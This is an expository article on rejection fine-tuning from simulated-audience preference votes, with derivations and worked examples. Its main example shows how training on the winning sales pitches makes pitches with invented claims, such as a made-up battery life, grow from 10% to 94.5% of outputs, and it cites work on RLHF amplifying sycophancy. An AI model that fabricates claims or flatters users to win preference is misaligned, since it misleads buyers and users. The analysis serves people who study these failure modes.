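# Rejection Fine-Tuning on Audience-Preferred Outputs, and What Binary Preference Labels Leave Out

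## Sampling, fine-tuning and preference labels

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model on its own output. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, an audience picks the one it prefers, and further training makes similar text more probable. For example, a model might read an online shop's description of a refurbished smartwatch and write two sales pitches. Twenty simulated shoppers, each played by a second language model, read both pitches and choose one. If twelve choose pitch A and eight choose pitch B, pitch B is discarded, and training makes the first model more likely to write text like pitch A. Batu El and James Zou (2025) used this method in *Moloch's Bargain* to train models to sell products, win votes and collect likes. Their example products include a renewed Samsung Galaxy watch, but the vote count here is hypothetical.

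Shops, campaigns and platforms can log clicks, votes and purchases very cheaply, so there are a huge number of records of what people chose. People's reasons for choosing mostly go unrecorded, and collecting them takes somebody's time.

### A language model as a probability distribution

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over texts. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these along the text gives the probability of the whole, as Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

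$$P_\theta(w) = P_\theta(w_1) \times P_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) \times P_\theta(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) \times \cdots \times P_\theta(w_T \mid w_1, \dots, w_{T-1})$$

Here $w$ is a text of $T$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_T$, the bar means "given", and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the statistical models of the 1990s, most of which predicted a word from the few words before it.

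A sales pitch always starts from a source text, called the anchor. For the watch, the anchor is the product description. The quantity of interest is therefore the conditional probability $\pi_\theta(m \mid a)$ that the model writes message $m$ in response to anchor $a$.

To produce a pitch, a computer draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Suppose that after "This watch is" the model gives "light" a probability of 0.5, "tough" 0.3 and "cheap" 0.2. Two separate draws agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so more often than not the two pitches differ at this word, and each then continues from different text. The differences accumulate over a paragraph. Even if two pitches had a 90% chance of agreeing at each token, the chance of a hundred tokens matching would be about 1 in 38,000.

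Temperature controls how much the samples vary. At temperature 1, the model samples from its probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likely tokens more strongly. At 0.5, for example, the probability of "light" rises from 0.5 to about 0.66. Close to zero, the model would write practically the same pitch every time, and the shoppers would have nothing to choose between. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common settings for rejection sampling, the sample-and-select step that gives RFT its name.

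### Training on a text makes it more probable

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of texts than the original training set. The standard method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the parameters to make the training texts more probable, which is equivalent to reducing the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(m \mid a)$.

Suppose a toy model can write only three pitches for the watch and stores one score for each. The probability of each pitch is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of all three exponentials. We then train the model for one step on the second pitch.

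| Pitch | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| "Looks like new." | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| "Tracks your heart rate." | 30.0% | 56.4% |
| "Comes with a guarantee." | 20.0% | 15.3% |

The step follows the slope of the loss, with a step size of 1, which is far larger than anyone would use in practice. It raises the score of the training pitch by one minus its probability, here 0.7, and lowers the other two scores by those pitches' probabilities, 0.5 and 0.2. The loss on the training pitch falls from 1.20 to 0.57. Nobody objected to the other two pitches, but they become less likely because probabilities have to add up to one.

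A real model uses the same parameters to produce every token of every text, rather than keeping a list of finished pitches. A training step that makes one watch pitch more probable therefore also slightly changes what the model writes about headphones. Without this spillover, training on some products would be useless for selling others.

Fine-tuning uses the same loss function as pretraining, the initial large-scale training on bulk text. The main difference, Lambert explains, is that the loss excludes the prompt tokens, so the model practices writing pitches rather than product descriptions. The choice of which tokens to include can matter a good deal. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which compares RFT with a reinforcement-learning method, reports that its original recipe did not train the token that ends a response. In the first round of runs, the share of validation responses cut off by the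 length limit rose to 36%, and the researchers restarted all the runs with that token included.

### What an audience can give back

The shoppers in the example hand back very little: A or B. That record of which of two responses the audience preferred, and nothing else, is a binary preference label. (Jiang and colleagues use "binary label" for something different, a yes-or-no mark on a single response, much like a thumbs up or down.)

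Other formats record more than a binary label does. A shopper could rank four pitches, which gives six pairwise choices. According to Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on rankings split into all their pairs. A shopper could also rate each pitch from 1 to 5, which shows whether the winner was excellent or just the better of two poor pitches. Only a written comment would address particular parts of a pitch, for example by saying that the guarantee is reassuring but the line about adventure is silly.

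Choices are a popular form of feedback because they are easy to make. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that picking the best response from a group takes far less effort than writing a good one. Jiang and colleagues note that comparisons and rankings are easy to collect but omit how strong the preference was and the reasons for it. Researchers sometimes collect more information than they use in training. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which people marked their preference between two responses on an eight-point scale, but the training used only which response they preferred. El and Zou's simulated shoppers wrote down their thoughts as well as their choices, but ordinary RFT does not use the thoughts.

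### From hidden scores to choices

To reason about what choices reveal, researchers need some assumption about where the choices come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a hidden score $r$, and the probability that the audience prefers A to B depends on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equivalently, each response has a positive strength whose logarithm is its score $r$. If pitch A has strength 3 and pitch B has strength 2, a shopper chooses A with probability 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. Their scores are 1.10 and 0.69, and putting the difference of 0.41 into the formula gives the same 60%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability.

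Under the model, the weaker pitch can win by chance. If twenty shoppers choose independently and each has a 60% chance of picking pitch A, pitch B still wins about 13% of votes, and another 12% end in a tie. The pitch that wins a vote therefore probably has the higher score, but it may not.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) argues that practice violates two assumptions in the hidden-score formula. One is that only score differences matter. The other is transitivity: if the audience tends to prefer A to B and B to C, it should tend to prefer A to C. An audience of three shoppers can violate transitivity. If one ranks the pitches A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, the audience prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, even though each shopper's ranking is consistent.

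*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes the seemingly sensible view that the Bradley–Terry model is a local approximation to a complicated process and is useful because it gives a simple loss function. Developers use that loss to train a reward model, a separate model that learns from many recorded choices to score any response. RFT doesn't need a reward model when the audience votes directly on the two pitches, because it uses only the winner.

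### Preferred and correct

Some tasks have a right answer that doesn't depend on who is reading. Lambert contrasts one such task, answering who is president of the United States, with a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. No poem is the right answer to that request, and readers may disagree about which poem is better.

Rejection sampling can select outputs by correctness or by preference, which is one source of confusion about the name. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on models for mathematical reasoning, uses "RFT" for a procedure that samples several solutions to a problem and trains only on those with a correct final answer, giving right answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. *Llama 2* (2023), on Meta's chat models, describes the same sampling step but uses a reward model to choose the outputs. El and Zou choose them by majority vote of the simulated audience.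 They also call their method STaR, after a technique that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, but the original STaR keeps lines of reasoning that lead to a correct answer. The training step is almost the same for sales pitches as for mathematics, but sales pitches have no correct answer to check against.

Elsewhere, "RFT" often stands for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the model using a numerical grade for each output and makes low-graded outputs less likely. El and Zou's RFT leaves the losing pitch out of the training data rather than training the model against it.

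A preferred response can be incorrect even when the labels are accurate. Lambert notes that the chosen response in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that sometimes every response in the comparison is wrong. The description of the Samsung watch is almost entirely boilerplate about how refurbished products are inspected, and it contains nothing about battery life. Suppose pitch A includes the claim that the watch lasts three days on a single charge. The shoppers see the pitches but not the description, so they can't check this, and a long battery life is a good reason to buy a watch. Twelve votes for pitch A would accurately record their preference, but training on it would make a pitch with an invented claim more probable.

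In the toy calculation, RFT makes the winning pitch more probable as a whole. A pitch combines some facts from the description, a tone, a length and perhaps a claim about the battery. Training on the winner makes all of these more probable together, including the parts that won no votes and the parts that lost some.

Reducing an audience's judgement to a choice also loses information. El and Zou argue that a single verdict on a whole message is a limited signal, because some parts of the message may have helped while others did harm. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes much the same criticism of reward models that learn from preference labels, because the label does not show which qualities decided the comparison or how much each of them counted. The label and the training step are the same whether twelve shoppers chose pitch A for its battery claim or chose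 it for its mention of the guarantee and in spite of the battery claim.

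## How rejection fine-tuning works, step by step

El and Zou ran the same procedure on three tasks. The anchors were electronics descriptions from an Amazon reviews dataset for the sales task, biographies of candidates for Congress for the elections task, and CNN and *Daily Mail* articles for the social media task. For each task, they drew 1,024 anchors for training and a separate 1,024 for evaluation.

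They trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each has about eight billion parameters, and anyone can download and retrain them. For one model on one task, the procedure is:

1. Put an anchor into a prompt. The sales prompt asks for a one-paragraph pitch that encourages customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".
2. Sample n = 2 candidate responses from the model. Each consists of a thinking block, in which the model works out what to write, and then the message itself.
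3. Show the two messages, without the thinking blocks, to k = 20 audience members. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini plays each of them from a short character biography.
4. Have each member write down some thoughts about the messages and choose one.
5. Keep the response with more votes, including its thinking block, and discard the other.
6. Repeat for all 1,024 anchors, then fine-tune the model on the responses kept.

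The characters come from Prodigy, a dataset of profiles. One is Dorothy from Kansas, who loves playing with her dog Toto, and another is a washed-up British actor from *Galaxy Quest*. The shopping prompt tells each character that they have come across two products and must buy one, so a pitch can win even when both pitches are bad. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience that had a randomly drawn age, sex, education level, income and urban or rural home instead of biographies.

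El and Zou define the winner as the "consensus top pick", or mode, of the twenty shoppers' votes, but give no rule for 10–10 ties. If every shopper voted independently and was equally likely to choose either pitch, about 180 of the 1,024 anchors (18%) would tie. The true number is probably lower, because some pitches are clearly better than the alternative and because one model simulates all twenty shoppers, which makes their votes more alike. Anyone repeating the experiment has to decide how to handle ties. Breaking them at random would add winners that the audience didn't prefer, and dropping them would shrink the training set.

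Ignoring ties, 20,480 votes become 1,024 training examples, each with one anchor and one response. The examples don't include the vote counts or the shoppers' written thoughts. El and Zou use the thoughts only in their second method, text feedback.

### The loss and the hidden thinking

The RFT loss is the standard fine-tuning loss, applied to the winners:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta\big(m_y^{(j)} \,\big|\, a^{(j)}\big)$$

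$N$ is the number of recorded comparisons, here 1,024, and the superscript $(j)$ marks the $j$-th one. Each comparison has an anchor $a$, candidate responses $m_1$ to $m_n$, and the index $y$ of the winner, which is 1 or 2 when there are two candidates. The loss is averaged over only the winning responses, so the wording of the losing responses doesn't affect it.

The winning response $m_y$ includes the thinking block. If $z$ is the thinking block and $\hat{m}$ is the message that the audience sees, the log-probability splits into two parts:

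$$\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a) = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid a) + \log \pi_\theta(\hat{m} \mid a, z)$$

The shoppers judged only the pitch, $\hat{m}$, but training makes both the pitch and the thinking block before it more probable. If the thinking block has 300 tokens and the pitch has 100, three quarters of the tokens in the loss are text that no shopper saw. Suppose the thinking block for the smartwatch pitch notes that the description gives no battery life, that buyers care about battery life, and that three days sounds good. If the pitch wins, training makes this line of thought more likely for other products too. It does the same for careful thinking that precedes a winning pitch, and for thinking that had nothing to do with the win.

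El and Zou did not adjust all eight billion parameters. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains small additions to them. For a frozen weight matrix $W$, LoRA uses

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices and the rank $r$ is the width of $B$ and the height of $A$. El and Zou set $r$ to 16 and $\alpha$ to 32, so the addition counts double. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the two thin matrices hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. El and Zou attached such additions to the projections in the attention and MLP (feed-forward) parts of the network, and used a dropout of 0.05, which randomly switches off 5% of the additions' inputs during training.

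Training lasted one epoch, or one pass through the data, with a batch size of 16, for a total of about 64 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose to 0.0002 over the first 3% of training and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. A run took one to two hours on a single GPU.

### Where the method came from

El and Zou also use the name STaR for RFT, but the original STaR had a different purpose. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) designed it to teach a model to reason step by step without first collecting thousands of worked solutions. They gave GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, a few worked examples followed by a new question. GPT-J produced a line of reasoning, or rationale, and then an answer. If the answer was correct, they kept the rationale for training.

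If the model's answer was wrong, Zelikman and colleagues had it try again with the correct answer as a hint. One question was where you put your grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model only had to explain why. If the new rationale led to the right answer, they kept it and removed the hint from the training example, as though the model had found the rationale unaided. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on everything they had kept, used the resulting model to produce the next set of rationales, and repeated this until performance levelled off. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the final model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

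El and Zou's RFT shares STaR's central idea of keeping a piece of reasoning because of what it led to, without grading the reasoning itself. STaR checks each answer against a key, so a question yields no training example if the model fails even with the hint, whereas a vote between two pitches produces a winner unless it ties. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that STaR also generates only one response per question, using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. El and Zou need two different responses for the shoppers to compare. They also describe a single round of sampling and training, while STaR has several.

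The hint has no counterpart in RFT, because nobody knows the winning pitch in advance. Zelikman and colleagues introduced the hint because their method otherwise stopped improving once the model could solve no new problems. Shoppers choosing between two pitches face a similar limit, because if neither pitch mentions the guarantee, they can't add it by voting.

Yuan and colleagues applied rejection sampling to mathematics in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), keeping varied solutions to the same problem. In one example, all the kept solutions reach the correct answer of 10, but some take two steps and others take one. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025), which credits the method to them, describes a version in which a stronger model such as GPT-4 writes the solutions, perhaps ten per problem, and all the correct ones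 join the original training data, so a problem can add several examples or none.

Xiong and colleagues treat "rejection sampling fine-tuning" as another name for RAFT, or reward-ranked fine-tuning. They cite Yuan's paper and Meta's Llama 2 report for the name. For Llama 2, Meta used a reward model in place of the answer key. RAFT samples n responses per prompt, keeps those with the highest reward, fine-tunes the model on them, and starts the next round from the current model.

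Since these methods share a training loss, papers often group them together. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites STaR together with Yuan's paper and writes its loss as plain supervised fine-tuning, which probably explains why El and Zou use both names for one method. *Agent Q* (2024) calls the whole group "reinforced fine-tuning", which also shortens to RFT. *BRiTE* (2025) connects the group to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method from 1977 that alternates between filling in missing data (the rationales, in STaR) and fitting a model to the completed data.

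### Other uses for the same votes

A shop could use the votes without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n pitches for each new product, a judge picks one, and the shop publishes it. The model's parameters never change, so the shop has to repeat the sampling and judging for every product. With RFT, the shop samples and judges only once, during training. Afterwards the model writes a single pitch per product without a judge, and the quality of that pitch depends on what the model learned from the earlier winners.

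Another option is to train a reward model on the votes first. The reward model can then score any number of new pitches without asking the audience again, which is valuable when the audience consists of real people. El and Zou's audience is a language model and easy to query, but the extra stage can still help. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy et al. (2026) investigated why training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning often beats fine-tuning directly on a fixed dataset. The explanation they found most support for applies to tasks where judging a response is easier than writing one. In these tasks, a fairly simple reward model is easy to learn from preference data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among models that score well under it, which takes less data.

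Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, skips the reward model but trains on both responses. With $m^+$ for the winner and $m^-$ for the loser, its loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(m^+ \mid a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m^+ \mid a)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(m^- \mid a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m^- \mid a)}\right)$$

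Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model before training. Each fraction shows how much more or less probable a response is than under the reference model. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the one in the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that scales the difference. The loss falls when the winner's fraction increases relative to the loser's. This can happen even if both responses become less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor, whereas the RFT loss on a pair can fall only if the winner becomes more probable. El and Zou recorded everything DPO needs but leave the method to future work.

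### RFT as a policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a "policy", and training adjusts its parameters to raise its average reward. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that average fastest. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares this gradient with that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning gradient averages over responses that experts wrote, while the policy gradient averages over the model's own responses, weighted by their rewards. RFT also trains on the model's own responses, so it is easy to connect to the policy gradient.

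Let $R(m, m')$ be 1 if the majority prefers response $m$ to response $m'$, and 0 otherwise. Let $\pi_0$ be the baseline, the model before training. The average reward against the baseline on anchor $a$ is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi_\theta,\; m' \sim \pi_0}\left[R(m, m')\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pitches drawn from the two models. $J(\theta)$ is therefore how often the model's pitch beats a baseline pitch. The rival has to come from a fixed model. If both pitches came from the model in training, one of the two would always win (ignoring ties), and the average reward would be one half whatever the parameters were.

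Only the probability of $m$ depends on $\theta$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi_\theta,\; m' \sim \pi_0}\left[R(m, m')\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(m \mid a)\right]$$

Before the first update, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_0$ are the same model. Either of the two sampled candidates can therefore play the part of $m$, with the other as its rival. Averaging over both gives an estimate of the gradient:

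$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(m_{\text{winner}} \mid a) + 0 \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(m_{\text{loser}} \mid a)\right]$$

The loser's term is zero because its reward is 0. The remaining term is half the step that reduces the RFT loss, and the factor of one half only changes the step size. RFT's first update is therefore a policy-gradient update with reward 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Zelikman and colleagues make a similar argument for STaR, where correct answers get reward 1 and incorrect answers get reward 0, so the incorrect ones don't contribute to the update.

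Other methods give the loser a negative weight. REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm, does so if a losing response earns a reward of −1. So does GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from the DeepSeekMath report, which subtracts the average reward of the responses to a prompt and divides by their standard deviation. Apart from an overall scale, these are the weights on $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ at the first update, when one of two responses has won:

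| Method | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1 | 1 | −1 |
| GRPO | 1 | −1 |
| DPO | β/2 | −β/2 |

In the toy model from the previous section, suppose "Tracks your heart rate." beats "Looks like new." The RFT step raised the winner's probability from 30% to 56.4% and lowered the loser's from 50% to 28.3%. With a weight of −1 on the loser and the same step size, the winner's probability rises to 68.0% and the loser's falls to 15.3%.

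Averaged over many pairs, though, giving the losers −1 doubles the first update without changing its direction. Probabilities add up to one, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(m \mid a)$ over the model's own responses is zero, and the average gradient from the losers is exactly the opposite of the average gradient from the winners. The methods still differ on any particular batch, and they diverge further as training continues.

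After the first update, RFT is no longer an exact policy gradient. El and Zou take all candidates from the baseline, so by the second of the 64 updates the candidates come from a slightly outdated model. Reinforcement learning can correct for this by multiplying each reward by the ratio $u = \pi_\theta(m \mid a)/\pi_0(m \mid a)$, but RFT does not.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, clarify what the uncorrected loss does. Fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the average reward, a quantity that the true average can never be below. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives the bound from the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Replacing the ratio with the right-hand side gives

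$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{m,\,m' \sim \pi_0}\left[R(m,m')\left(1 + \log \pi_\theta(m \mid a) - \log \pi_0(m \mid a)\right)\right]$$

Only the reward times $\log \pi_\theta(m \mid a)$ changes during training. With rewards of 1 and 0, this term is the log-probability of the winners, which RFT maximises. The step requires non-negative rewards, because multiplying by a negative reward would reverse the inequality.

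*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the reference. It can loosen quickly for long responses. If training makes each of 400 tokens 1% more probable, the ratio for the whole response is about 54, but $1 + \log u$ is about 5. Qin and Springenberg therefore propose a variant that puts importance weights back into the loss and limits their size. They report that it can outperform ordinary fine-tuning on filtered data, and that it reached 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

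Leaving out the losers also makes training more stable. A winner's log-probability can't rise above zero, but a loser's can fall without limit, so a method that pushes losers down can keep reducing its loss while damaging the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes dropping negative examples as a simple way to avoid this. However, the model stays closer to the one that generated the samples, and can improve only so far before it needs new samples.

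### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with several other algorithms on mathematics problems, using an automatic checker to reward correct answers. In each iteration they took 1,024 problems, and for RAFT and GRPO they sampled four responses to each. They tuned the settings of every algorithm separately, which makes the comparison fairer than one with a neglected baseline. The scores are average accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of test problems:

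| Algorithm | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not reported |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older and more complicated reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a second network alongside the model. RAFT++ is RAFT with the ratio correction and a limit on how large the ratio can get. With the correction but no limit, the model did worse than with plain RAFT.

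RAFT++ nearly matches GRPO while training only on correct responses. It learned faster at first, but slowed down after about 100 iterations, when its outputs had become less varied, and GRPO overtook it. The earlier *Agent Q* reported that filtered fine-tuning tended to trail standard reinforcement learning, especially on reasoning tasks. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest the gap can be small when researchers tune the simple method properly and keep drawing new samples.

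They also found that most of GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE came from ignoring problems to which every response was wrong. GRPO ignores these problems because all their rewards are equal, so subtracting the average leaves zero. El and Zou's data can't mark every response as a failure, because a decided vote always has one winner. If both pitches for the smartwatch invent a battery life, one of them still enters the training set as a success.

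Developers also combine rejection fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *CUA-Master* (2026), on models that operate a computer, first fine-tunes on action sequences that have passed a check, restarting from the same base model in every round, as STaR does. It then uses reinforcement learning to keep improving the model after fine-tuning stops helping, with rewards based on whether the task succeeded on the computer. El and Zou leave GRPO and DPO to future work, so their experiments don't show how either would perform when the reward is an audience's preference.

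## What selection does to the model's output

The RFT loss describes how training treats one winning pitch. To work out how training changes the model's output as a whole, we can assume that it works perfectly, so that the new model writes each pitch exactly as often as it appears among the winners. Real training is imperfect, but this assumption shortens the algebra, and the direction of the change is usually the same.

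### The update rule

Take a single anchor, such as the smartwatch description, and let $\pi_0(m)$ be the probability that the baseline writes pitch $m$ for it. Let $W(m)$ be the chance that $m$ beats a fresh draw from the same model:

$$W(m) = \sum_{m'} \pi_0(m')\, P(m \succ m')$$

Here $P(m \succ m')$ is the probability that the audience picks $m$ over $m'$. A coin toss settles ties, so a pitch beats an identical copy half the time.

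With two candidates, a pitch can become the winner as the first draw or as the second. Either way, the model has to write it, with probability $\pi_0(m)$, and it has to beat the other draw, with probability $W(m)$. Adding the two cases gives the share of winners that are pitch $m$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, maximum likelihood reproduces the distribution of the training texts, so this is also the new model's output:

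$$\pi_1(m) = 2\,\pi_0(m)\,W(m)$$

The new probabilities add up to one because the average of $W$ over the model's own pitches is exactly one half. A pitch becomes more probable if its $W$ is above one half and less probable if below. Since $W$ can't exceed 1, one round can at most double a pitch's probability. A pitch the baseline never writes stays at zero.

### Features that go with winning

Shops care less about individual pitches than about features that many pitches share, such as a mention of the guarantee. Let $f(m)$ be 1 if pitch $m$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $f$ is then the feature's share of the output. After the update this average is $2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[fW]$. Before it, the average was $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f]$, which equals $2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W]$ because the last factor is one half. Subtracting gives

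$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f] = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(f, W)$$

The covariance is positive when pitches with the feature win more often than pitches without it. For a feature with share $s$, the right-hand side equals $2s(1-s)$ times the difference in average $W$ between pitches with the feature and pitches without it. The formula doesn't depend on why a pitch wins, so a feature spreads if it is correlated with winning, whether it causes the win or merely appears in the same pitches as something that does.

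*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, but the theorem holds for any feature. If a judge picks the best of $n$ responses according to a fixed score, the feature's share changes by $n\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, U^{n-1})$, where $U$ is the fraction of the model's responses that score no higher than the given response. With $n = 2$ and no ties, $U$ equals $W$. The paper also points out that, for a related training method, the shift is proportional to $s(1-s)$, so the share hardly changes for a feature that the model almost never or almost always produces.

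The exponent matters for developers who sample more than two candidates. Suppose an exotic claim is rare, and a pitch that makes it beats only 10% of the model's other pitches four times in five, but 99% of them one time in five. Picking the best of two cuts the claim's share by about 44%, because its average rank is poor. Picking the best of a hundred multiplies the share by about 7, because the winner almost always comes from the top of the ranking.

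### An example with three kinds of pitch

Suppose most of the baseline's pitches for the watch are plain and true, some are vivid and true, and a few are vivid but include an invented detail, such as the three-day battery life. The audience picks a vivid true pitch over a plain one 60% of the time. It picks a pitch with an invented detail over a plain one 70% of the time, and over a vivid true one 60% of the time.

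| Kind of pitch | Share before | W | Share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, true | 60% | 0.45 | 54% |
| Vivid, true | 30% | 0.55 | 33% |
| Vivid, invented detail | 10% | 0.65 | 13% |

For example, $W$ for the invented kind is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65, so its new share is 2 × 10% × 0.65 = 13%, which makes invented details 30% more common. The commercial gain is much smaller, since a pitch from the new model beats a pitch from the old one with probability 0.54 × 0.45 + 0.33 × 0.55 + 0.13 × 0.65, or 50.9%.

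In this version the invented detail wins votes by itself, but it would spread even if it didn't. Suppose shoppers don't care about the detail, so that both kinds of vivid pitch beat plain ones 60% of the time and split the votes evenly against each other. The share of invented pitches still grows, from 10% to 11.2%, because every invention comes in a vivid pitch. The share can grow even when the invention loses votes. Suppose vivid true pitches still beat plain ones 60% of the time, but invented ones beat plain ones only 57% of the time and lose to vivid true ones 55% of the time. A vivid true pitch then does better than an invented one against both plain and vivid opponents, but the invented share still rises to 10.5%, since most of its opponents are plain.

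### How far one round can go

The covariance formula also works for quantities other than yes-or-no features. Taking $W$ itself as the feature gives the average rise in the chance of beating the baseline:

$$\text{excess win rate} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(W)$$

In the example the variance is 0.0045, which gives the 0.9 points above. If all pitches were equally good, the variance would be zero and selection would achieve nothing.

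At the other extreme, suppose the audience has a consistent ranking of all possible pitches, applies it without error, and never sees two pitches it likes equally. A counting argument then gives the best result for one perfectly learned round. Draw three pitches from the baseline, two as the candidates and one as the fresh pitch that the winner has to beat. Each of the three is equally likely to be the best, so the better candidate beats the fresh pitch two times in three. That is a win rate of 66.7%, or an excess of 16.7 points. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same argument to get a win rate of $n/(n+1)$ for $n$ candidates.

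Ties and noisy votes lower this figure. In a toy example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has only two equally probable outputs, one better than the other. The better of two samples from this model beats a fresh draw only 62.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

Researchers also measure how far the output has moved from the original model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_1(m)/\pi_0(m))$ over pitches that the new model writes. For two candidates the ratio inside the logarithm is $2W$. With the consistent ranking, $W$ takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often among the baseline's pitches, and has density $2w$ among the winners. The divergence is therefore

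$$\int_0^1 2w \log(2w)\, dw = \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.193$$

For the best of $n$, the corresponding formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, with natural logarithms.

| Candidates | Highest win rate over the baseline | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.193 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.636 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.204 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.835 |

Many earlier papers treated the divergence formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. In their two-output model, the true divergence at $n = 2$ is 0.131. The formula is nearly exact when every individual response is unlikely, as is generally true of paragraph-long sales pitches.

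Selection is efficient by this measure. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) compared best-of-n with the best possible trade-off between win rate and divergence in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. At $n = 2$, where the gap is widest, best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point below the optimum. They therefore favour best-of-n, because it raises the win rate while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible.

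However, a particular feature can change a lot even when the divergence is small. In the three-pitch example, the divergence is only 0.009, yet invented details rise by 30%. The divergence is an average over everything the model writes, so a large relative change in something rare barely affects it. In experiments by Gui and colleagues, response length similarly varied widely between models in ways that the estimated divergence did not reflect.

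### Repeated rounds

A shop could sample new pitches from the trained model, hold another vote and train again. The same update then applies to the new shares, as long as the audience's tastes stay the same. After a second round the example gives 47.6% plain, 35.7% vivid and true, and 16.7% invented. Continuing the calculation gives:

| Rounds | Plain, true | Vivid, true | Vivid, invented detail |
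|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 54.0% | 33.0% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 47.6% | 35.7% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 28.2% | 40.1% | 31.7% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 30.5% | 63.0% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 5.4% | 94.5% |

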